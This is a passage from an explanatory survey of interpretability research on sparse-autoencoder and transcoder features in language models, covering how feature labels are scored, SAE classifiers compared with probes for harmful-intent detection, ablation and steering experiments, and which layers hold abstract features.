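Some features are easier to understand from the tokens they promote than from the passages that activate them. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. An abstract feature might not promote any recognisable group of tokens, so its connections to other features may be more informative. For example, the danger group's links to the chemical words and the refusal features fit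 its label. But this evidence depends on the labels of the neighbouring features, which are also guesses.

### How another model scores the label

Researchers check a feature's label by giving it to a language model, which then predicts where the feature is active. In an early method called simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests with yes-or-no answers, which take less compute. In detection, the model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random models, it predicts whether marked tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of the labels, compared with 0.59 for detection.

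Running both tests can expose a label that names the right words but leaves out the context. Such a label scores well on fuzzing because the feature is active on those words. It scores worse on detection if the same words also appear in passages where the feature is inactive.

This safeguard would probably fail for a rare word like "ammonia". To compare labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Suppose a danger feature is active mostly at "ammonia" and gets the label "the word ammonia". Hardly any of 100 random inactive passages would mention ammonia, so the wrong label would sort nearly all 200 passages correctly. Testing the label on harmless mentions of ammonia, such as those in passages about fertiliser or refrigeration, would reveal the mistake. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of inactive passages needs more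 work.

Typical scores are well below perfect even on the easy version. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, tended to be higher than recall, the share of real activations that the label predicted. Labels that describe the strongest examples and miss the weaker ones would produce this pattern.

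### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

Neuronpedia has three labels for one feature at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "bleach", GPT-4o mini labelled it "words related to safety and chemical reactions in industrial contexts", and o4-mini described it as detecting the word "bleach". It would be an input feature if the Gemini and o4-mini labels are right, but it may be an abstract one if the GPT-4o mini label is right. The two OpenAI models used the same labelling method, so the method can't explain why their labels differ.

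The tokens the feature promotes suggest that it responds to the word "bleach" more than to a meaning. The token " bleach" ranks first with a score of 0.09, and " Ble" and " ble" are also promoted. But unrelated fragments such as "*scale" score 0.06, so the margin is small. Better evidence would come from testing the feature on texts about bleached hair or coral, and on texts about factory safety that never mention bleach.

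The feature is active on 0.002% of tokens, or about 200 times in 10 million tokens. With so few examples, a narrow collection of text could easily leave out some of the feature's uses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a case where this happened. The published examples for one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested it was about making bombs. The researchers then tried more varied prompts, and the feature was more active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on a question about how to make a bomb. It was also active on the bomb emoji and on usernames and names in code that contained the word.

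The explanation "making bombs" was therefore too specific. "The word bomb" would also be wrong, because the feature responds to the emoji, which contains none of the word's letters. The feature seems to respond to the idea of a bomb in several written forms, which is more general than a word and less specific than a harmful request. Many features may fall in between like this, so a test has to compare more than two explanations.

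Even a useful feature can have a misleading label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that picked out Italian concepts almost perfectly. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### A test for the cleaning feature

A proper test starts from rival explanations and uses texts on which they disagree. For the cleaning feature, at least four explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern of activity:

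| Text | Danger of mixing | Both product names | Cleaning products | Danger of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She mixed bleach and ammonia and began to cough." | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "The toilet cleaner and the window spray gave off a choking gas." | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| A French warning about the same two chemicals | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "Bleach is half price this week." | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
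| "Bleach is in aisle 3 and ammonia in aisle 9." | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "Dilute the bleach with water." | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "The ice on the lake is too thin to walk on." | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The sentence about coughing fits all four explanations, and the feature's strongest examples in ordinary text are probably much like it. The shopping sentence about aisles is more useful because it contains both names but describes no mixing. A real test would need many texts of each kind, including some that mention ammonia alone and some with other harmless pairs. Researchers should write the texts and choose the threshold for "active" before they look at the results. They would have to record the feature's highest strength in each text, since it might peak at "ammonia" in one sentence and at the last word of another.

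Translating test prompts can reveal limits in a feature that English text would not. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was labelled as mentions of living rooms. On English sentences with the phrase "living room", its AUC was 0.99. AUC is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). The AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, and the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English, but the feature responded to the English phrase rather than to the idea of a living room. Other features are active on the same content in several languages, so each feature has to be tested separately.

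### Why rare hazards lower the precision

Suppose researchers run the test on 100 hazardous texts and 10,000 others, and the feature is active on 80 of the hazardous texts and 40 of the others. If the feature's activity is treated as a prediction that a text is hazardous, the recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The precision is 80 out of the 120 texts on which the feature was active, or 67%.

Recall does not depend on how many harmless texts the test includes, but precision does. If $h$ is the share of texts that are hazardous, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless texts on which the feature is active, then

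$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

In the example, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 40/10{,}000 = 0.004$. For a million texts, the same feature would give these results:

| Share of hazardous texts | Hazardous texts with the feature active | Other texts with the feature active | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| About 1 in 100, as in the test | 7,921 | 3,960 | 67% |
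| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 4,000 | 2% |

The feature looks nearly perfect when tested on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, as in much automatic scoring. But in ordinary text, warnings about mixing cleaning products are presumably much rarer than one in 10,000. Paulo and colleagues similarly note that a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so it is very important that a label correctly rules out contexts where the feature is inactive.

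A precision of 2% does not necessarily mean that the label is wrong. The label is too narrow if the 40 false alarms in the test are mostly warnings about other chemicals, but it is the wrong kind of label if they are mostly fertiliser recipes containing the word "ammonia". Precision also depends on how strong the feature's activity must be to count. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 60 of the hazardous texts and 2 of the others. Recall falls to 60%, but precision in the test rises to 97%, and with hazards at 1 in 10,000 it would be 23% instead of 2%. A label might therefore describe a feature's strong activity well and its weak activity badly, so researchers should report how well it fits each.

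### Sums without a plus sign

A feature for arithmetic is easier to test than one for danger, because a sum has a fixed answer, whereas somebody has to judge whether each text involves danger, and people may disagree about borderline cases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The feature was also active on some texts with no visible sum, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of journal citations.

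In the table, the feature was active where the model had to predict when an observation ended by adding the usual length of an observation to the start time. In one of the citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text contains 36 but not 1959, so the model has to supply the number ending in 9 from what it has learned about the journal.

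These two texts are some of the strongest evidence that a feature can respond to meaning. Neither has a plus sign or a request to add anything, and the citation doesn't contain both numbers. A labelling model given these passages among ordinary sums might well have treated them as noise.

A sceptic could reply that texts full of numbers offer many possible sums, so someone looking for a 6 and a 9 will often find them. But if the two numbers to be added are fixed in advance and their last digits are random, one ends in 6 and the other in 9 only 2% of the time. Researchers could look up each journal's founding year beforehand, then count over a large set of citations to see whether the feature picks out that 2%. Nobody could label texts this exactly for the danger of mixing chemicals.

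### SAE features against probes

Researchers can also test for meaning by building a classifier from SAE features and comparing it with a probe on the raw activations, using text unlike the training text. A classifier that has learned the wording of its training examples should do worse when the wording changes. Many researchers expected the SAE classifier to do better than the probe, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

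An early result from Anthropic suggested that features respond to meaning. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They translated a test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and also re-encoded text in base64. On this set, the classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. The researchers described the work as preliminary, and they had trained the SAE on a large extra share of biology text. On their "human" dataset, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

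Kantamneni and colleagues think the raw-activation baseline in that study was too weak. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value anywhere in the prompt, both for each feature and for each dimension of the raw activations. A feature's highest value shows whether the property occurs at all, but a single dimension mixes many features, so its highest value means little.

A probe that learns how much weight to give each token is a better baseline than a probe on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both on 60 datasets. SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest value beat the last-token probes in 19.6% of cases, but won in only 8.7% when the weighted probes were also available.

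Their main comparison covered 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's usual methods improved the results when the researcher picked the best method on validation data. On average it did not, even with very few training examples or very uneven classes. They also compared the two methods directly using incorrect training labels, and SAE classifiers did no better.

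On eight datasets with unfamiliar test data, SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary probes. They may have relied on irrelevant features, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and lowered it on a third, but the loss on unfamiliar data was much larger than these gains. A better explanation may be that even the most relevant features can fail on unfamiliar data, as the living-room feature did on French.

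Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for harmful intent in a user's request, a property closer to the cleaning example. Their unfamiliar data included disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks on harmful-looking text, such as finding synonyms for its main words. In such cases the wording is misleading about the intent. A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of about 0.999 on these data.

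No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they generalized less well than the probe. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar data.

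The comparison slightly favors the probes. SAE features had shown that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before training anything. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to detect question marks.

Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses. The SAE might lack the right features or distort them. The SAE might also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case sparsity would not help a classifier choose between them.

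In these studies, the activations contain enough information to recognise harmful intent in new wording, which is good evidence that the model tracks more than words. But the SAEs tested did not isolate that information in one feature. This fits the shared-geometry view fairly well, although a probe can itself combine several signals, and a better SAE might still find a single feature. None of these studies tested the cross-layer transcoder that produced the danger group in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

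### Training on stretches of text

Part of the problem may be what SAEs learn to rebuild. The vector at "ammonia" contains information about the word, its grammar and the formatting around it, as well as the subject of the passage. An ordinary SAE has to spend its few active features on all of these. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead train SAEs on chunks, which are continuous stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. They average the activations $h_t$ over the $L$ tokens of a chunk $A$:

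$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

The SAE then describes the whole chunk with one set of features. If $\hat{y}(\mu)$ is its output for a chunk average $\mu$, and $B$ is a neighbouring chunk from the same document, two of their designs minimise these errors, leaving out a rescaling and a term that revives inactive features:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\Big)$$

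Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. Suppose one chunk of a safety leaflet warns against mixing two cleaners and the next describes the symptoms of breathing the fumes. The subject of the warning helps predict the next chunk, but its exact words are little help. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't carry words from one into the other. A third design, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks with one dictionary and gives less weight to predicting the neighbour.

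Anything that stays the same throughout a document helps predict a neighbouring chunk, including language, genre and layout as well as meaning. A Cross-Chunk feature for safety leaflets could be active on a leaflet about ladders as well as one about bleach.

Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same billion tokens and 65,536 features each. They compared their SAEs with two token-level designs, BatchTopK and a Temporal SAE that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features.

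| Test | Best chunk-level SAE | Best token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features that pass as high-level concepts | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Matching passage among the top five results | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |
| Backtracking detected without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both designs) |

To count high-level features, a language model judged each feature from ten examples that strongly activated it, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six examples shared a concept and no rule about words or formatting could explain them. The share of features that passed doubled, but about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed. The judge saw only strong examples, so a pass is little evidence of what a feature responds to when it is weakly active.

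The retrieval test used only the similarity of each SAE's features to match a passage with another from the same document among 749 candidates. The two passages shared very few words. Cross-Chunk had an obvious advantage because it was trained to do something close to predicting a neighbouring passage, but the result shows that this training carries over to new documents, even when the passages have little vocabulary in common.

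The test for backtracking is the most relevant to the cleaning feature. Backtracking means revising a plan after an obstacle, and writers often signal it with words such as "wait". Wang and colleagues first chose one feature per SAE that detected backtracking in ordinary examples. Another language model then rewrote held-out passages, once to remove the cue words but keep the backtracking, and once to do the reverse. The sentences about a choking gas and about supermarket aisles use the same idea.

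But the gap between 66% and under 5% overstates the general difference. The rewriting removed the words on which the token-level features had been active, while the other version deliberately kept them. Wang and colleagues defend this as a realistic test of searching for reasoning that lacks familiar cues. It is a fair test of whether the token-level features depend on those words, but the researchers made no comparable attempt to find and remove whatever the chunk-level features depended on. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the best recall across the five kinds of reasoning in the study.

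The results also depend on how researchers combine token scores. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's features over 128-token chunks and set new thresholds, its rejection rate for passages with cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 percentage points, but its recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points. All the results come from one layer of one model, and language models wrote the reasoning passages and judged the features.

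Averaging could also hide the signal in the cleaning request. If a danger feature has strength 10 at one token of a 128-token chunk and is inactive elsewhere, its average strength is 0.08. The original request is shorter than the smallest training chunk, and an average over it would not show whether the danger signal first appears at "ammonia" or only at the end.

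## Does the model use the feature?

A property can be readable from a model's activations and still have no effect on what the model writes. GPT-2 small, for example, represents the weekdays in a circle but answers questions about them no better than chance. A feature could respond to the danger of mixing chemicals, however it is worded, and still play no part in a refusal. Researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing it while the model runs and seeing how the output changes.

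### Ablation, steering and swapping

If an SAE feature has strength $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, setting it to a new strength $s$ means changing the activation vector as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + (s - f_i)\,v_i$$

Ablation sets $s$ to 0, while steering sets it to a value the researcher chooses. In a swap, the researcher suppresses one feature and activates another in its place, usually one that was active on a different prompt.

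Ablation tests whether the output on a given prompt depends on the feature, but it can miss features that the model does use. Suppose a model refuses whenever two danger signals add up to more than 1, and each has a strength of 1.2. Ablating either one leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses, although both signals contribute. Ablating both stops the refusal, which is one reason to ablate whole groups of features.

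Steering tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour when the rest of the context stays the same. Even if it is, the model may normally produce that behaviour in some other way.

Swapping one feature for another can test whether the features play a specific role, because their labels predict a particular new answer. Many kinds of damage would stop a model from giving the right answer, but few would make it give that particular wrong answer.

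### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it uses two routes. It identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves the capital of Texas, and it also uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then activate a group that promotes "Austin".

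The researchers inhibited each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its original strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model give an answer that was not a capital. A single memorised association would not explain these results, so the model represents the state and the kind of answer at least partly separately.

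For the swap, they ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The California features might instead promote "Sacramento" directly, just because the two words often occur together. The model stopped naming capitals when the "say a capital" group was inhibited, which is evidence against this. A more direct test would be to ask for the state's largest city and see whether the same swap gives "Los Angeles". A comparable test in the cleaning study would be to replace the danger group with features for another hazard, such as electrocution, and see whether the warning changes to match.

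In arithmetic, we can predict more exactly how replacing a feature should change the model's output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts 1995 as the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, it uses the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9. The output changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

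Ameisen and colleagues got less consistent results for 36 + 59. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91, so the researchers advise caution about the first result.

A feature's role can also depend on its position in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line are often active at the line break before that line. Steering them at the line break changed the final word, but steering them at other positions had no effect. If the features promoted the word wherever they were active, steering them just before the end of the line should have worked too. Inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems made the model end the line with the inserted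 word in 70% of cases. The researchers report no such success rate for most of their other examples.

### From antonyms to synonyms

The relation between two words is more abstract than a state, because the same relation can hold between many pairs of words in any language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the middle layers, a group of antonym features was active at the last token of the prompt. An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" activated a similar group of synonym features at the same depth.

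The researchers inhibited the antonym features in all three prompts and activated the English synonym features in their place. The model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The synonym features therefore seem to represent the relation, while other features determine the language. If the synonym features had promoted English words, the French and Chinese prompts should have produced English answers. The researchers also made separate edits that changed "small" to "hot" or changed the language of the answer, leaving the rest of the request intact.

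Antonym and synonym features have opposite functions, but their directions are not opposite. The directions they respond to all have positive dot products with one another, and the directions they write are at most slightly opposed. Inhibiting the antonym features is therefore not just another way of activating the synonym features.

To get these results, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength on the original English prompt. The answer changed at about four times the original strength, fairly consistently across the three languages. At their original strength, the inserted features apparently did not change the answer.

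### Why strong interventions are weaker evidence

At six times its natural strength, a feature can affect parts of the model that it doesn't normally affect. Suppose the synonym direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the direction that an unrelated feature responds to, and the unrelated feature has a threshold of 0.2. At a strength of 1, the overlap adds 0.05 and the unrelated feature stays inactive. At a strength of 6, it adds 0.3 and the unrelated feature becomes active. If that changes the answer, the effect is real but doesn't occur in ordinary use.

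A very strong feature also weakens all the other signals, because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer's attention and MLP. If the residual stream vector has length 10 and a feature adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the total length becomes about 10.2, and rescaling shrinks the other signals to 98% of their former size. If the feature is six times as strong, it adds a vector of length 12, the total length becomes about 15.6, and the other signals shrink to 64%. The answer could then change partly because the model has lost other information, such as the instruction to give an opposite.

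Another, less troubling explanation, from the cleaning study, is that the CLT captures only part of the signal. The correct synonyms in three languages make this more plausible, since general disruption would rarely produce them. The experiment is good evidence that the synonym features can set the relation between the words, but much weaker evidence about how much they contribute at their usual strength.

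### What constrained patching guarantees

Steering a CLT feature is more complicated than steering an SAE feature, because a CLT feature writes to many layers. If researchers added its output at every layer while the model ran, they could count its effect twice, since the change at layer 2 might already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, the method behind the ablations in the cleaning study. In a chosen range of layers, they change the contribution of feature $s$ to each original MLP output $y^{\ell}$ by a factor $M$:

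$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Setting $M = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting $M = -1$ reverses its contribution. The MLP outputs in the range stay fixed at their new values, and the attention patterns stay fixed at their original values. The MLPs after the range run normally.

Suppose that the graph shows feature $s$ raising feature $t$, which raises feature $u$, which promotes a token. If the range ends at the layer where $t$ takes its input, the input to $t$ changes by

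$$(M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge weight in the graph. This agreement is guaranteed because the researchers calculated the edge from the same output vectors, the same attention patterns and the same input direction. In the earlier invented example, "ammonia" had an edge of 1.2 to the danger feature. Ablating "ammonia" with this method would lower the danger feature's input by 1.2 even if the graph were wrong about everything that follows.

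The step from $t$ to $u$ is a real test if it happens after the range of layers, because the model's own MLPs then compute it. In the Dallas experiment, the fall in the Texas features after inhibiting Dallas may be largely automatic, depending on that range, but the change from "Austin" to another capital is not automatic.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much their ablations on 20 prompts changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence over all paths in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's strength. So the indirect paths contain some real information about the model.

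### When steering is unreliable

The Claude experiments are successes that the researchers chose to publish. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by o4-mini.

The first example worked well. A coffee feature at layer 18 was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and more active the more closely a sentence related to the subject. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, it wrote about a health product instead of coffee when asked about a Swedish breakfast item from Brazil.

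Other features needed very different strengths, such as a coefficient of 10 for one representing regret and sadness and 15 for one representing phrases like "would have". Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the model behave chaotically in early layers, and had little influence in late ones. The effect also depended on the context, and the researchers had trouble distinguishing features with similar subjects. If several similar features move the output in the same direction, steering one is poor evidence that the model was using that one in particular.

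Steering can also expose a wrong label. A feature at layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". Steering it to −20 on a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature was evidently about the letters "coff". Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on "exposure" in photography, and negative steering suppressed the word there too. Both features affected the output, but in ways that contradicted their labels.

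Ronge and colleagues looked at a small number of examples and judged most results by reading them, so they can't say how common these failures are. They argue that for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are concerning. They also criticise an earlier Anthropic test, which found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general abilities, since a feature that did nothing would also pass.

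### Are single-token features necessary?

Ablating a feature at its ordinary strength avoids the problem of extreme values, and researchers can automate it for thousands of features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test. It covers features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, because it is clear which token each of these features should affect.

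They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, ablated one feature at a time and measured the change in its token's logit wherever the feature was active. As controls, they ablated other features of similar strength from the same SAE. Ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer. They also read a ranking of tokens directly from the residual stream at the ablated layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within about twice its value before the ablation.

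| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

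These effects are small for features described as "necessary". In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, ablating a feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the token's odds by about 2% and 23%, respectively. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for only 13% of the features for content nouns, a category that would include "bleach".

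Part of the effect could also bypass the later layers. Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions resemble a token's vector, and Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so subtracting such a direction directly lowers that token's score. They therefore compared some of the features with others equally well aligned with a token, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

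Cho and colleagues found that ablating late features had a large effect on the token's logit. Ablating early features changed the logit very little but disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much. Ronge and colleagues' finding that steering late layers has little influence seems to conflict with this because they looked for changes in the text as a whole, not in one token's score. A late feature can replace "coffin" with "casket" without changing what the passage is about.

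The SAE family mattered too. Cho and colleagues interpret the high figures for LlamaScope as redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information, but a feature that captures only a small part of the signal would give the same result. The table also doesn't show whether the high figures come from LlamaScope or from the models it was built for. Gemma 3 1B allows a fairer comparison because two SAE families cover it. On that model, BatchTopK had a significant effect in twice as many layers as the other family. The activation function alone doesn't explain this difference, since changing only that at one layer of Gemma 2 2B reversed it. The remaining possible explanations are the training data, the dictionary size and other training details.

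For abstract features, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that causal results from one SAE hold for another. If a feature for a single word can matter under one SAE and hardly matter under another, the same could easily happen with a feature for dangerous mixtures. A null result from one SAE would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

Cho and colleagues did not test abstract features, so their study doesn't show whether these features are necessary or redundant. They describe the extension to more complex features as a plausible argument rather than a result. Abstract features might have fewer backups than word features, because the model has to compute an abstract property, while the identity of a word is available from the start. Or they might have more, because a dictionary can split one general property into many specific features.

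### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In all these tests, a researcher must choose which output to measure and can miss effects elsewhere. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, first use the model's weights to predict what a feature should affect, without running the model on any text, and then ablate the feature to check the prediction. They compare the direction the feature responds to with the model's input token vectors to predict which tokens should activate it, and the direction it writes with the output token vectors to predict which tokens it should promote.

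They also calculate how the feature affects attention in the next layer. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more information moves between the two positions. If feature $i$ is active at the current position and feature $j$ at an earlier one, their contribution to this score, leaving out rescaling, is

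$$s_{ij} = \frac{(v_i W_Q)\cdot(v_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices and $d$ is the length of the two vectors.

In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features had a clear link to a group of tokens. The share was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output vectors, links to input tokens were common early on and almost disappeared after the first third of the layers. The share of features linked to output tokens rose to over half in the last layer. In both model families, attention scores had the largest magnitudes in the middle layers.

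Some features without a clear token link are not abstract. A feature counted as linked only if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and it met other criteria. A feature that promotes "toxic", "fumes" and "hazard" would probably fail the spelling test, even if it were an ordinary output feature.

The ablations mostly confirmed the predictions. Removing a feature with a token link changed the logit of its top token more than removing a matched control in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. These effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found, probably in part because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the passage where it was most active.

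One attention test ablated features that should strongly affect where a position draws its information from. This changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a control. Ablating features that should make their own position a target of attention had 9 to 37 times the effect of ablating controls.

A danger feature at "ammonia" might likewise act mainly by making later positions take in more information from that word. Neither an attribution graph nor a list of promoted tokens would show this. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in the antonym experiment, where the antonym features seem to affect the word "large" by changing attention. The weight-based method could help find such roles, but it covers only the next layer's attention and leaves out effects through the MLPs.

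### Circuit tracing on a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, so we can't check its graph against that circuit. GPT-2 small is a better test case because Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out in 2023 much of how it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover this circuit with a CLT of about 590,000 features.

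Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the most influential features at the last token. It then tried about 100 starting years and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible end year. Several features were clearly relevant. One was active before the later dates in chronological lists, including a date in Roman numerals, so it responded to more than particular digits.

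The individual features did not match the known neurons very well. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, which would make it quite abstract, but it has no obvious use in comparing years.

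Some of the mismatch may come from selecting features on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts. The narrow features might also perform a proper comparison together, even if none does so alone. But a CLT can reproduce the model's outputs through different steps from the model's own, and Goodfire calculated the features' contributions without ablating or steering any of them. Ablating them across many starting years would help show whether GPT-2 relies on these special cases or the CLT has split one general comparison into many narrow features.

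## Are the middle layers where abstraction happens?

A model has to compute an abstract property from the words before it can use it, and it has to use it before it predicts the next token. Abstract features must therefore occur somewhere between the model's input and output, but they don't have to be concentrated in the middle third of the layers.

Part of the usual pattern comes from how researchers sort features. Ameisen and colleagues count a feature as abstract if they can't easily label it as an input or output feature, so a layer with few input and output features will seem to have many abstract ones. A fair test needs a measure of abstractness that researchers fix in advance and apply to every layer.

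### Early evidence of stages

The idea that depth matters is older than SAEs. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney and colleagues trained probes on the layers of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They found information about a word's part of speech in earlier layers than information about what a pronoun refers to.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues surveyed individual neurons. Many in the early layers joined word fragments into words and phrases, many in the late layers turned concepts back into tokens, and the more abstract neurons were in the middle layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and proposed four stages of inference in which the model first assembles words from tokens, then builds features of their meaning, then gathers support for possible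 next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction. Abstract features would belong mainly to the second stage.

### Why a combination takes an extra step

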